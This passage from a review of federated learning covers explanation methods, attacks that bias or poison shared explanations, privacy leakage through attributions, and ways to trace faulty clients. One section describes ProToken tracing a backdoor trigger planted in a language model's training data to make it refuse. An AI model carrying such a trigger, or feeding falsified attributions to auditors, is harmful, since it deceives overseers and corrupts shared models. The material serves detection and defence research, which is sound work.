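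*XAI FL-IDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, calculates SHAP scores at each client and on a test set held by the server. Engineers can then see where a client's scores differ from the overall pattern. The comparison requires a representative test set that the server is allowed to hold.

Scores are harder to share when two organisations, such as a bank and a shop, hold different facts about the same people. *FedMTFI* (2026) describes a method by Wang and colleagues in which the host, say the bank, gets a score for each of its own features but only one combined score for all of the shop's. The bank could learn that shopping data lowered a customer's credit score, but not which purchases lowered it.

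### Local, pooled and built-in explanations

In the simplest approach, each client explains its own predictions using its own data. The explanations stay with the client and can closely reflect local conditions, but the hospitals in the age example could not meaningfully compare their results.

Clients can instead send average attributions to the server, which pools them into one explanation for the whole federation. This needs little communication but can hide differences between clients. If age raises predictions by 0.4 at one hospital and lowers them by 0.4 at another, its pooled score is zero even though it affects predictions at both.

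Federations can also train a model that people can read directly, such as a set of rules or a decision tree. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo, 2025) gives as examples federated fuzzy rule systems, whose rules can partly apply, and gradient-boosted trees. These models are readable only if they are small. In Gul and Homayounvala's study, each client trained 500 trees up to 20 levels deep, which nobody could follow by hand, so the researchers used SHAP to explain them.

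Neural additive models are a compromise between a readable model and an ordinary neural network. They use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and g converts the expected outcome to a suitable scale, for example from a probability to a number with no upper or lower limit. Each f is a curve that people can plot, and together the curves show everything the model does. In this form, the model cannot learn that a fever matters more in older patients, because that would require a network that takes both age and temperature as inputs.

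In *FedNAMs*, Nanda, Balija and Sahoo (2025) trained such models across three simulated clients. On a heart-disease dataset of 1,025 records, maximum heart rate contributed most at two clients but ranked eighth of 13 features at the third. Predicted risk rose with age at some clients and fell or fluctuated at others. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the clients may need different models. However, they do not report giving the clients different kinds of patients, so some of the differences could be chance variation in a few hundred records.

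Averaging curves that slope in opposite directions gives a flat curve, as with pooled attributions. *FedNAMs* describes averaging both the networks' weights and their curves, but these two calculations usually give different results. Nanda and colleagues say the method loses little accuracy, but provide no table of accuracies to support this.

### Aligning explanations during training

Researchers call disagreement between clients' explanations of the same class or prediction explanation drift. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, designed a method called xFedAlign to reduce it, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML. Clients train the shared model as usual and build explanations alongside it:

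1. Each client trains a surrogate, a small model that imitates the shared model's predictions on the client's data.
2. It calculates attributions from the surrogate, rescales them to add up to one, and averages them for each class. For handwritten digits, this gives ten maps of 784 pixels each.
3. It keeps the 128 highest scores in each map, limits their size, rounds them, adds noise and sends them to the server.
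4. The server takes the median of the clients' scores for each pixel, which produces a shared explanation for each class.
5. Clients receive the shared explanations and adjust their surrogates to bring their own explanations closer to them.

The last step changes only the surrogates. It does not make the shared model's own reasoning more consistent.

Wasif and colleagues simulated eight clients for 15 rounds on six small benchmarks of images, text and tables, with IID and non-IID splits. They measured drift as the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between each client's explanation and a reference explanation. This divergence is 0 when two explanations are identical and about 0.69 when they have no features in common.

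The table gives their results on handwritten digits (MNIST). The insertion score measures how confident the model becomes when pixels are added to a blank image in order of their attributions. A high score means the explanation picked out pixels the model relies on.

| Method | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Drift, IID | Drift, non-IID | Insertion score, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no explanations | 98.6% | 93.0% | – | – | – |
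| Separate local explanations | 98.2% | 92.7% | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.737 |
| Pooled attributions | 98.3% | 93.0% | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.747 |
| Interpretable model | 90.4% | 44.9% | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.425 |
| xFedAlign | 98.6% | 93.0% | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.843 |

The drift of local explanations rose more than fivefold when clients had different mixtures of digits. But with uneven data, drift fell from 0.302 to 0.263 on news articles and from 0.0068 to 0.0014 on credit-card fraud. In the uneven fraud test, xFedAlign's drift was 0.0018, slightly higher than that of the local explanations.

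The interpretable model's score of 44.9% may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. It had only 7,850 weights, exactly one for each combination of pixel and digit plus ten constants, so it was a simple linear model, which is a poor choice for images. On non-IID census data for predicting income, the interpretable model scored 79.0% and FedAvg 79.7%. These results are weak evidence of how small rule sets or additive models would perform on hospital tables, where many federations would want to use them.

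#### Why the drift scores are hard to compare

Each method's drift is measured against its own reference: for separate explanations, the clients' average; for pooled attributions, the server's template; for the interpretable model, its weights; and for xFedAlign, the shared explanation that clients train their surrogates to match.

The choice of reference can change the result considerably. Suppose one client gives age 80% of the credit and temperature 20%, and another client gives the reverse. The drift is about 0.05 when measured against their average but about 0.10 when measured against the first client's explanation, even though the clients' disagreement is the same. The gap between 0.110 and 0.076 in the table therefore does not show how much closer xFedAlign brought the clients to each other. A fairer test would compare every pair of clients on the same images.

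Other experiments by Wasif and colleagues avoid this problem by varying one part of xFedAlign at a time. The alignment step reduced drift by only 9%, from 0.0925 to 0.0841. Noise had a larger effect, as drift was 0.133 without it. Wasif and colleagues think mild noise smooths out the peculiarities of individual clients before the server takes the median.

Drift also rose to 0.116 when clients trained their surrogates for four passes instead of one. Longer training should make a surrogate match its client's model more closely, so some of the low drift may come from surrogates too crude to show real differences. But the insertion scores barely changed, so the extra training did not clearly improve the explanations.

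xFedAlign's apparent gains in accuracy are doubtful. On an uneven split of brain scans, accuracy was 77.9% with xFedAlign, 69.6% with separate explanations, 46.4% under plain FedAvg and 14.2% with pooled attributions. All four should train the same classifier and differ only in how they explain it. The gaps probably reflect unstable training or differences in the set-up, especially as guessing would score about 50% on this two-class task.

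The method adds fairly little overhead. On handwritten digits, it added about 10 kilobytes to the 1,590 that each round already required. Training took about a fifth longer on a graphics processor and two-thirds longer on an ordinary one.

### Manipulated explanations

A dishonest hospital could hide the role of age by choosing its reference patients. If their mean age is 60, age gets a score of 0.02 × (60 − 60) = 0 for a 60-year-old. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that a company under audit can make a sensitive feature look less important in this way without changing its model. They chose the biased samples to avoid detection. An auditor of a federation would have difficulty noticing this because they may not be allowed to see the records from which a client drew its sample.

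Clients can also poison a shared explanation by sending false attributions. They keep the model accurate, so accuracy tests do not reveal the attack. Wasif and colleagues simulated attackers who exaggerated the importance of chosen pixels. The table shows how much of the list of the 128 most important pixels changed.

| Share of malicious clients | Pooled attributions | xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
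| 20% | 38.3% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

Using the median protected xFedAlign when there were few attackers, but with 40% attackers it did no better than pooling. The repeated value of 38.3% suggests that the attack had reached a built-in limit, such as a fixed set of target pixels, so a more flexible attacker may be able to do more damage than the table shows.

This protection also conflicts with xFedAlign's privacy claims. Wasif and colleagues say that secure aggregation reveals only the average of the clients' attributions, but the server needs each client's scores to calculate a median. A real system would have to drop either the median or secure aggregation, or use slower cryptography to calculate the median without revealing the scores.

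### What explanations reveal

An explanation can disclose data from the record it explains. Suppose an outsider obtains the score of +0.4 for a patient's age and knows that the weight on age is 0.02 and the reference mean is 40. The outsider can then calculate the patient's age as 40 + 0.4/0.02 = 60. Members of a federation usually have the global model and therefore its weights. A common reference set makes their explanations comparable, but it also gives every member the mean needed for this calculation.

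Similar attacks work on more complicated models. An attacker can submit many inputs, collect their SHAP scores and learn to infer inputs from scores. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) shows that estimated scores still contain information about private features as long as the random error in the estimates varies less than the scores. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including a demonstration of this attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker still needs the victim's explanation, which could come from a leaked report or one the victim shared.

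Explanations can also make membership inference easier. Small changes to a record often affect a model's predictions less if the model trained on that record, so the record's attributions can vary less from feature to feature. How much this reveals depends on the model and data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack based on counterfactuals, similar inputs that would have received a different decision. In one setting it identified 5.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, but in several others it did little better than guessing.

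Switching off the explanation service does not always help, because attackers can sometimes calculate explanations themselves. A client that holds the global model can do so easily.

#### Adding noise to explanations

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on non-federated models, using three image datasets. Adding noise to the explanation scores, limiting extreme ones or hiding some of them reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

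Gul and Homayounvala tested adding noise to a federated model's explanations in a federation of three simulated banks. Their attacker used SHAP scores for membership inference, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 61.7% of the time with the central model, 51.6% with the federated model without noise and 49.8% with noise. Eight of the ten most important features remained in the top ten after the noise was added.

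They conclude that federated training reduced leakage and that noise removed the rest, but the evidence for the second claim is weak. The attacker made only 1,200 guesses, so chance alone would typically move the accuracy by about 1.4 points. The attacker's 51.6% accuracy against the federated model without noise is therefore already hard to distinguish from guessing. The central and federated models also had different settings, which could explain part of the drop from 61.7%.

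The stated privacy guarantee, ε = 1.2, is also too optimistic. The method limits the Euclidean length of each set of scores, but the type of noise it uses has to match the sum of the absolute changes across all the scores. With 40 features, that sum can be several times larger than the length.

Gul and Homayounvala's comparison of where to add noise is more convincing. Adding noise to the explanations left the fraud detector's predictions unchanged, but adding it to the trees' outputs with the same settings made the detector no better than guessing. However, noise on the explanations protects people only from attackers who see those explanations and not the model itself, so it offers little protection against other members of the federation.

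Wasif and colleagues also report less membership leakage with xFedAlign, but the attack they describe in detail uses the shared model's predictions and no explanations. They acknowledge that the attributions that clients send could reveal which patterns are common among a client's users, especially over many rounds.

### When clients should disagree

Clients with the same model, input and reference data should get the same explanation, apart from small errors in estimated scores. If two hospitals that are supposed to share all three get clearly different explanations for a patient, one of them may have an outdated model, a software fault or a manipulated explanation. Average scores can differ without any fault when clients have different patients. For example, age is unlikely to have the same average score at a children's hospital and a care home.

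Differences between clients can also help staff find bad data. In the earlier example of a clinic whose thermometer is stuck at 37 °C, the average recorded temperature is also 37. With a linear model and the clinic's own records as the reference, temperature therefore gets a score of zero for every patient, while other clinics would see both positive and negative scores. The clinic's staff could notice this contrast and check the thermometer, but they might miss it if the software had adjusted the clinic's explanations to resemble everyone else's.

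The median in xFedAlign can cause this problem. If a feature is among the most important at three of eight hospitals and the other five leave it out of their lists, its median is zero before noise is added. The alignment step then leads the three hospitals to give less weight to a feature that may matter a great deal to their patients. Wasif and colleagues warn that a single global explanation can misrepresent individual clients, and that agreement does not guarantee fairness or show what causes an outcome.

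Zuziak and colleagues group clients whose updates point in similar directions and train a separate model for each group, instead of one model for all clients. They test how this grouping affects explanations of individual images. Hospitals with similar patients could compare explanations within their group without obscuring how their group differs from the others. But the clients in these experiments differed only in which labels they had and how often each label appeared, so the results may not carry over to hospitals whose patients differ in age or whose scanners produce different images.

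## Finding the client behind an error

When a model trained on pooled data makes a mistake, engineers usually inspect the data. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy et al., 2019) lists what engineers look at, including random examples, misclassified examples, and examples from groups of users for whom the model does badly. In federated learning, engineers cannot inspect any of these examples.

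Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) describe further obstacles in *FedDebug*. Clients come and go, so engineers may not be able to repeat a faulty round with the same participants. Pausing training to investigate would leave every client waiting. Asking clients to test each other's models would add to their computation and could leak data. Developers therefore often resort to trial and error, training with different subsets of clients until the problem goes away.

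### Comparing clients' neurons

FedDebug records every client's model and reported losses in each round, so an engineer can step back through earlier rounds while training continues. If a round looks suspicious, the software searches for a client whose model behaves differently from the rest:

1. It generates random images and keeps up to ten on which several clients' models agree about the label, with a different group agreeing each time.
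2. It runs each image through every client's model and notes which neurons are active.
3. It leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models.
4. It names the client whose omission gives the highest count.

Suppose neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5 are active in client A's model; 1, 2, 3 and 6 in B's; 1, 2 and 3 in C's; and only 2 and 7 in D's. Without D, the other three models share three active neurons. Without A, B or C, the remaining three share only neuron 2, so FedDebug identifies D as the faulty client. FedDebug needs no real images or correct labels, because it only compares the models with each other.

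FedDebug found the faulty client every time in tests with 10, 30 or 50 clients, one of which had only wrong labels. When 40% of the faulty client's labels were wrong, the success rate was about 58% with one type of network and 87.5% with another. With two to seven faulty clients, the average success rate was 90.3%, but it was only 50 to 80% for one network in a federation of 50 clients. The search took about 2% as long as a round of training.

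These tests were easy in that no honest client had unusual data. In the non-IID setting, clients had different amounts of data but random mixtures of labels. The procedure also always flags a client, even if every client is honest.

### Tracing a single prediction

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) is a method for identifying the client that contributed most to a particular prediction. It relies on FedAvg, which makes each weight in the global model a weighted average of the clients' weights. Suppose a neuron has a single input with value 2, and two clients with equal amounts of data give that input weights of 3 and 1. The global weight is 2, so the neuron's sum is 4. The first client contributed 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 of this sum, and the second contributed 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.

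TraceFL multiplies these contributions by the neuron's gradient, which measures how strongly the neuron affects the prediction. For client k and neuron j, the result is

cⱼ × pₖ × Σᵢ wₖᵢ zᵢ

where cⱼ is the gradient, pₖ the client's share of the data, wₖᵢ its weights and zᵢ the neuron's inputs in the global model. TraceFL adds up these values over all neurons, counting later layers more, and ranks the clients.

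Gill and colleagues compared the two methods on wrong predictions by giving one of ten clients false labels for one class. In the colon images, for example, they relabelled one kind of cancer tissue as fat. The table shows how often each method found the client with false labels. The clients' data become more alike from left to right.

| Images | FedDebug, very uneven data | FedDebug, less uneven | FedDebug, least uneven | TraceFL, all three |
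|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal scans | 0% | 21.5% | 44.4% | 100% |
| Colon tissue | 0% | 54.7% | 68.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 20.0% | 11.3% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 14.0% | 86.0% | 36.0% | 100% |

FedDebug averaged 32%, compared with TraceFL's reported 99%, but TraceFL's average includes text classification, which FedDebug cannot handle. FedDebug's results fell so far partly because only one class had false labels and because honest clients now differed too. On both medical datasets, it never found the faulty client when the data were very uneven.

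TraceFL also scored about 99% on correct predictions, but this result is less impressive because an answer counted as right if the named client had any training data with the predicted label. When many clients have that label, a random choice would often be right.

TraceFL can also identify the wrong client. It divides responsibility for a prediction among the clients in the latest round, all of which started from the same global model. If a client corrupted that model several rounds earlier, its influence is already in every client's starting weights. If the error comes from client drift, or from a disease that no hospital has seen, no client is at fault, but TraceFL still ranks one first.

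Both methods need each client's individual model, which secure aggregation hides to protect clients' data. TraceFL still worked when Gill and colleagues added noise for differential privacy, but the noise was probably too weak to protect anyone. Their noise settings ranged from 0.003 to 0.012. If these are values of the usual noise multiplier z, they are close to the 0.01 for which Augenstein and colleagues calculated an ε of about ten million in one simulation.

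### Tracing the output of language models

TraceFL handles models that choose from a fixed list of labels. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to generated text. For each token, it runs a layer with a client's weights on the layer's input from the global model and measures how strongly the output favours that token. It then adds up the scores over the whole response. To save time, it examines only two parts of each of the last few blocks of the network.

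A language model has already learned a lot before federated training, so researchers usually cannot tell where a sentence it generates came from. Gill and colleagues therefore gave two of six clients data containing a backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the model refuse to answer. ProToken identified one of those two clients as the source 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. With 55 clients, 25 of which had the trigger, it was right 92% of the time on one model and 95% on another.

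This is good evidence that ProToken can trace a planted sentence. The tests did not cover ordinary answers, which are harder to trace because they may draw on several clients and on earlier training. The models tested were also small, with at most about a billion weights. The method also needs every client's model.

### Marks in the training data

A data owner can make tracing easier by marking the data beforehand. In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) consider a publisher that wants to know which clients trained on its documents in breach of a licence. The publisher either rewrites the documents to favour words from a secret list or adds invented facts, such as the birth year of a nonexistent person. A model trained on the documents picks up the pattern.

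Testing the global model shows only that some client used the documents. To find out which one, FedAttr estimates each client's update from sums that secure aggregation allows. Suppose the target client's update is 8 and the others' are 2, 3, 5 and 6. The server requests the sum of the updates from the target and two random others, then subtracts the sum from two random clients other than the target. One draw might give (8 + 5 + 6) − (2 + 3) = 14 and another (8 + 2 + 3) − (5 + 6) = 2. Over many draws, the other clients' updates cancel out and the average approaches 8. These two draws already average exactly 8, so the server would have to reject the pair to avoid exposing the target's update.

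The publisher then measures how much the estimated update strengthens the pattern in the current global model, and combines the results over several rounds. Comparing the update with the global model is necessary because that model soon contains the pattern too. A detector that checked the updates without this comparison wrongly flagged at least 57% of the innocent clients.

When three of ten clients had used marked documents, FedAttr identified all three after five rounds and flagged no others. When the clients' data were very uneven, it identified only 67% of the clients that had used marked documents, and on the most uneven split it also wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

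Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what the estimate of one client's update reveals, assuming that clients' data are IID. The limit does not cover a server that combines all the sums it receives. Suppose three clients hold 2, 5 and 8, and the server learns the sum of each pair: 7, 10 and 13. These add up to 30, which counts each client twice, so the three values total 15 and the third client must hold 15 − 7 = 8. In the main experiment, the server received 100 sums per round from only ten clients, which would normally be enough to calculate every update exactly. FedAttr therefore gives up much of the protection that secure aggregation is supposed to provide.

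Marks can also record where data came from. In *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) have clients hide a code in each training image. The code depends on the time, the place, the identity of a server that monitors the local power grid, and a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce a valid code. But a valid code shows only that a keyholder vouched for the time and place, so a scan with the wrong diagnosis would still pass. Checking the code also requires the image, so the method is more useful to a hospital's own staff than to an engineer at the central server.

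### Scoring each client's contribution

Instead of tracing one error, a federation can measure how much each client improves the model overall. It can use the scores to share out rewards or to look for bad data. The best-known score is the Shapley value, which uses the same formula as SHAP but with clients in place of features and the performance of a model trained by each group of clients in place of the average prediction. A client's score is therefore the average change in performance when it joins, over every possible joining order. Suppose three clients produce these accuracies:

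| Clients | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

A adds 0.20 if it joins first. If it joins second, it adds 0.10 after B or 0.18 after C, an average of 0.14. If it joins last, it adds 0.09. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.09, or about 0.143. B's is the same. C adds nothing if it joins first, −0.02 if second and −0.03 if last, so its value is about −0.017. The three values add up to 0.27, the full gain from 0.50 to 0.77.

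The calculation needs a model for every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each client. Three clients have 8 groups, ten have 1,024 and 30 have more than a billion. Researchers use several shortcuts:

- **Sampling:** The server averages over a random selection of joining orders, the usual approximation according to *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025).
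- **Reusing updates:** The server combines different subsets of the updates from each round and tests the results, which avoids training new models. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, describe a faster version, GTG-Shapley, which also skips rounds that barely improved the model and samples the joining orders.
- **Leave-one-out:** The server compares the full model with one that lacks the client. This gives A and B 0.09 each and C −0.03. The total is only 0.15, because A and B partly duplicate each other and each looks less useful when the other is present.

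Secure aggregation prevents the server from using most of these methods. A client can still subtract its own update from the total, so *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clients measure contributions themselves. Its first score averages what a client adds when it joins first and when it joins last. In the example, this gives 0.145, 0.145 and −0.015 before rescaling, close to the exact values. However, clients report their own results and can lie about them.

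Each client's second score uses only the other clients' reports. A and B score about 0.10 each and C about 0.06, so C gets credit even though it made the model worse. A client cannot raise its own score directly, but it can misreport the figures that determine its rivals' scores.

Contribution scores also depend on choices unrelated to a client's data. Pejo and colleagues found that changing the aggregation rule could shift the scores substantially, and that a malicious client could raise its own score or lower a competitor's. *FedRandom* (2026) treats the scores from different aggregation methods as noisy measurements and averages them. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that randomness in training adds uncertainty. With 200 test patients, an accuracy of 0.77 has a standard error of about three percentage points, as large as the biggest effect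 C had.

### A low score can mean rare patients

C's negative score could come from bad labels, but an honest hospital could get the same score. Suppose C treats a rare disease that affects 4% of the test patients. Without C, the model is right for 82.5% of the common patients and 20% of the rare ones, or 80% overall. With C, it is right for 76.9% of the common patients and 80% of the rare ones, or 77% overall. C's score is negative because overall accuracy falls by three points, even though accuracy on the rare disease quadruples.

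If half the test patients had the disease, C would raise accuracy from about 51% to 78%. The score therefore depends on whose patients are in the test set. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume a test set that represents the whole population, but even such a set contains few patients with a rare disease. Scores based on how closely a client's update matches the global one can also penalise unusual hospitals. Before excluding a client with a low score, engineers should break the results down by patient group and ask the site to check its records.

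### Debugging with synthetic data

Engineers who cannot see real examples may be able to learn from artificial ones. Augenstein and colleagues at Google trained generative models on clients' data with differential privacy, then examined the models' output. They tested this on two bugs they had planted.

The first bug affected text from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions. In 10% of sentences, the software wrongly joined the first two words. An engineer would notice only that the number of unknown words had risen. The researchers trained one model to generate sentences and another to generate unknown words. The generated sentences had too many unknown words at the start. Before the bug, the most likely unknown words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". Afterwards, they were "i have" and "i am", whose spaces showed that the software was joining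 words. The privacy guarantee was fairly weak, with an ε of 9.22.

The second bug swapped light and dark in images of handwriting on half the phones. The researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real images, so phones trained it and the server trained the generator. The researchers trained one GAN on data from users for whom the handwriting model worked well and another on data from those for whom it worked badly. Comparing the two GANs' images made the inversion obvious, even though the images were crude.

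The image experiment had only 3,400 users, too few for meaningful privacy. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that with two million users and 1,000 in each round, the same quality would be possible with an ε of about 1.5 to 2.4.

This approach can reveal what kind of fault exists but is unsuited to finding a single bad client. User-level differential privacy limits how much any one user can affect the generated examples, so one hospital's mislabelled scans should be almost invisible, although a bug on half of all phones shows up clearly. Augenstein and colleagues also warn that bugs in a small share of the data are hard to catch, and that repeatedly tuning the generator uses up the privacy budget.

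### Removing a client's influence

Excluding a bad client from future rounds does not undo what it has already contributed. The most reliable remedy is to retrain from the beginning without it. For Google's Japanese keyboard model, for example, this would mean repeating all 3,000 rounds, and phones may no longer have the same data.

An option that takes less computation is to roll back to a saved model from before the client joined and continue from there. FedDebug does this with its "fix and replay" function, which recalculates the global model of the faulty round without the client, replaces the later model and resumes training. Rollback works well if the client joined recently, but if it took part from the first round, there is no clean model to return to. Gill and colleagues measured how well FedDebug finds faulty clients, but not how accurate the repaired model is.

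Subtracting the client's stored updates can give the wrong model, because the other clients have already reacted to them. In the original clinic example, the model started at 8 days and settled near 10, because Clinic A pulled it towards 12 and Clinic B towards 4. After 20 rounds, B's weighted updates add up to −14.5. Subtracting them gives a prediction of 24.5 days, while retraining with A alone would give 12. The subtraction overshoots because it leaves in A's updates, many of which only counteracted B's.

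Federated unlearning methods try to approximate the retrained model with less work than retraining takes. Some replay the stored updates, with occasional corrections from the remaining clients. Others train the model to do worse on the departing client's data, then train it on the remaining clients' data to restore its performance. Methods that need a client's past updates conflict with secure aggregation, and those that need its data require its cooperation, which a malicious client is unlikely to give.

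#### Checking that the removal worked

The clearest test of a repair is to compare the repaired model with one retrained without the client. Researchers can do this in small experiments, but an operator with the resources to retrain would simply use the retrained model. Two training runs also produce different weights even without tampering, so the comparison has to be between the models' predictions.

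Membership inference is a test that takes less computation. If an attack could recognise the client's records before the removal and does no better than guessing afterwards, the model has probably lost much of what it learned from them, though a stronger attack might still succeed. Another test checks whether the model has lost a mark, such as the invented facts in FedAttr's documents, but a model that has lost the mark may still retain other parts of the data.

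The right test depends on why the client is leaving. A hospital that withdraws its patients' records needs evidence that the model no longer reveals them. If the problem was false labels, engineers need to check that the error is gone, using correctly labelled cases from other sites. They should also check rare groups separately, because removing the only hospital that treats a disease can make the model worse for patients with that disease even as its overall accuracy rises.

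## What deployed systems use and what regulators require

Most federated learning software still combines updates by plain averaging. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 list FedAvg, and five list no other method. Only three list a robust aggregation rule. IBM FL offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the open-source framework Flower offer Krum and Bulyan.

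Privacy techniques are much more common. Every platform in the survey lists at least one, and 12 list differential privacy. Because differential privacy usually includes norm bounding, or clipping, some platforms may have more protection against bad updates than the survey shows. Flower's strategy page lists server-side and client-side clipping, but only the server-side version restrains a malicious client.

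### What the current documentation lists

The survey labels Flower a simulator, although it also connects real clients over a network. Besides the robust aggregation rules listed in the survey, Flower's current documentation lists Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

The survey omits NVIDIA FLARE, which hospital networks in Europe and the United States have used. NVIDIA's *FL Algorithms* lists FedAvg, FedProx and several other training methods, but no robust aggregation rule. The default is often a weighted average, according to NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.aggregators package*. Each site's weight normally depends on how many local training iterations it ran, but the operator can set fixed weights instead, which would stop a clinic from gaining influence by overstating its size. NVIDIA notes that users can also plug in their own aggregation rule, but someone has to write and test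 it.

The documentation for FATE, a framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, matches the survey's entry for it. The *Homo NN* page describes standard FedAvg with secure aggregation and mentions no robust aggregation rule.

Documentation shows which options operators have, but not which ones they use. A federation that uses Flower may well run FedAvg, and a company with its own engineers may have added defences it has never described.

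### Why operators keep plain averaging

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to defences being complicated to implement, needing a lot of computation or requiring extra infrastructure. This explanation is weak for a small federation, because with ten hospitals Krum compares only 45 pairs of updates, and norm bounding takes even less work. It is much stronger for rounds with thousands of phones, and for any federation that uses secure aggregation, where the server would need slow cryptography to apply most robust rules.

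Lost accuracy is a good reason to avoid some aggregation rules, such as Krum, but norm bounding and the trimmed mean lost none on average when Shejwalkar and colleagues tested them without attacks.

Another reason is that the members of many federations know each other. *Advances in APPFL* (2024), which presents another framework, argues that admitting only trusted and known clients addresses security concerns at their root. In *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues consider it unlikely that someone inside an academic medical centre would act maliciously, but they worry more about federations with external partners. Two of these seven researchers work at NVIDIA, and the others work at a university hospital in Oregon that took part in a federated network of the US National Cancer Institute.

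Trust between members makes deliberate poisoning less likely, because admission checks keep out fake clients and an institution that breaks a contract has a lot to lose. But it does little about faults, which are the better documented problem in hospital projects. The site that outlined brain tumours wrongly in the 71-site project was a known partner acting in good faith. Admission checks also wouldn't stop an intruder who took over a hospital's computer, because the intruder would have the hospital's valid credentials.

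### Flaws in the software

An attacker may not need to poison a model if the software that trains it has an ordinary security flaw. Federated learning programs constantly exchange models, converting each one into bytes to send it (serialisation) and rebuilding it at the other end (deserialisation). Some formats make rebuilding dangerous. A file in Python's pickle format, for example, can contain instructions that the receiving computer runs while loading it.

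Several frameworks have had this problem:

- NVIDIA FLARE used pickle in versions before 2.1.4. According to OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), an attacker on the network without any privileges might have been able to run code remotely. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.
- vantage6, another framework, used pickle by default before version 4.0.0, as OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) records. This flaw scored 5.5.
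- NVIDIA FLARE had a similar flaw in FOBS, its own message format, in all versions before 2.7.2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) gives it a score of 8.8. NVIDIA lists FOBS among its security features, under secure serialisation.

The FOBS flaw requires a low level of access, which a dishonest member of a federation might have. A separate flaw in FLARE's web dashboard requires no access. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) gives the dashboard flaw a score of 9.8 and states that an attacker could use it to gain extra privileges, tamper with data or run code. The US cybersecurity agency recorded no known exploitation of either flaw when it assessed them in April 2026. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists a total of three flaws that version 2.7.2 fixes.

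Someone who can run code on the server can replace the global model directly, whatever aggregation rule the server uses, and read every update that secure aggregation doesn't hide. Poisoning, by contrast, can take many rounds and may fail. Unlike poisoning, the software flaws that give this access can be fixed simply by installing the new version. Updating during training conflicts with the advice to freeze all software until training ends, so a federation needs an agreed way to pause and update every site at once.

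### Controlling which clients can connect

In Flower, any client can connect unless the operator changes the default settings. Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* explains that the default automatic mode checks a signature on each request. This stops one client from impersonating another, but unknown clients can still join. An attacker who can reach such a server could therefore add any number of fake clients. To prevent this, the operator has to start the server in a stricter mode, turn on encrypted connections and register each client's public key.

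NVIDIA FLARE is stricter by default. According to NVIDIA, an administrator issues each site a "startup kit" with a certificate and a private key, and the server and the site then verify each other's identity. NVIDIA's *Communication Security* also describes two weaker options, one in which only the server proves its identity and one without encryption.

Both systems depend on people to protect the keys. A valid key proves that a message came from someone who holds it, but not that the records used to produce the update are correct. Registering keys by hand is also practical only for institutions, so a phone network needs automatic device checks.

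### How many projects go beyond simulation

According to reviews, most research on federated learning in healthcare never reaches clinical use. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, write that only 5.2% of 612 recent studies (about 32) involved real clinical applications. This often repeated figure comes from a 2024 systematic review by Teo, Jin and colleagues in *Cell Reports Medicine*, so it excludes later studies.

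*Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) found 25 real deployments among 772 papers, or 3.2%. In the older, smaller review by Li and colleagues, 10 of 107 studies, or 9.3%, reported a real deployment.

The newer review found fewer deployments in a larger set of papers, so the two reviews probably used different search or counting methods, and the drop from 5.2% to 3.2% does not show that deployment is declining. The percentage also falls when the number of published simulations grows faster than the number of deployments. None of these figures is a count of models in routine care, because a project can train a model across real hospitals without any doctor ever using it.

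Pitsik and colleagues report that real deployments generally performed almost as well as centralised training, and conclude that the main obstacles are infrastructure and organisation, not algorithms. That fits the evidence from hospitals, but failed projects are less likely to produce a paper. Two of the barriers they list, uneven data and unvalidated privacy mechanisms, are at least partly technical.

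### Three years in the Nordic-Baltic network

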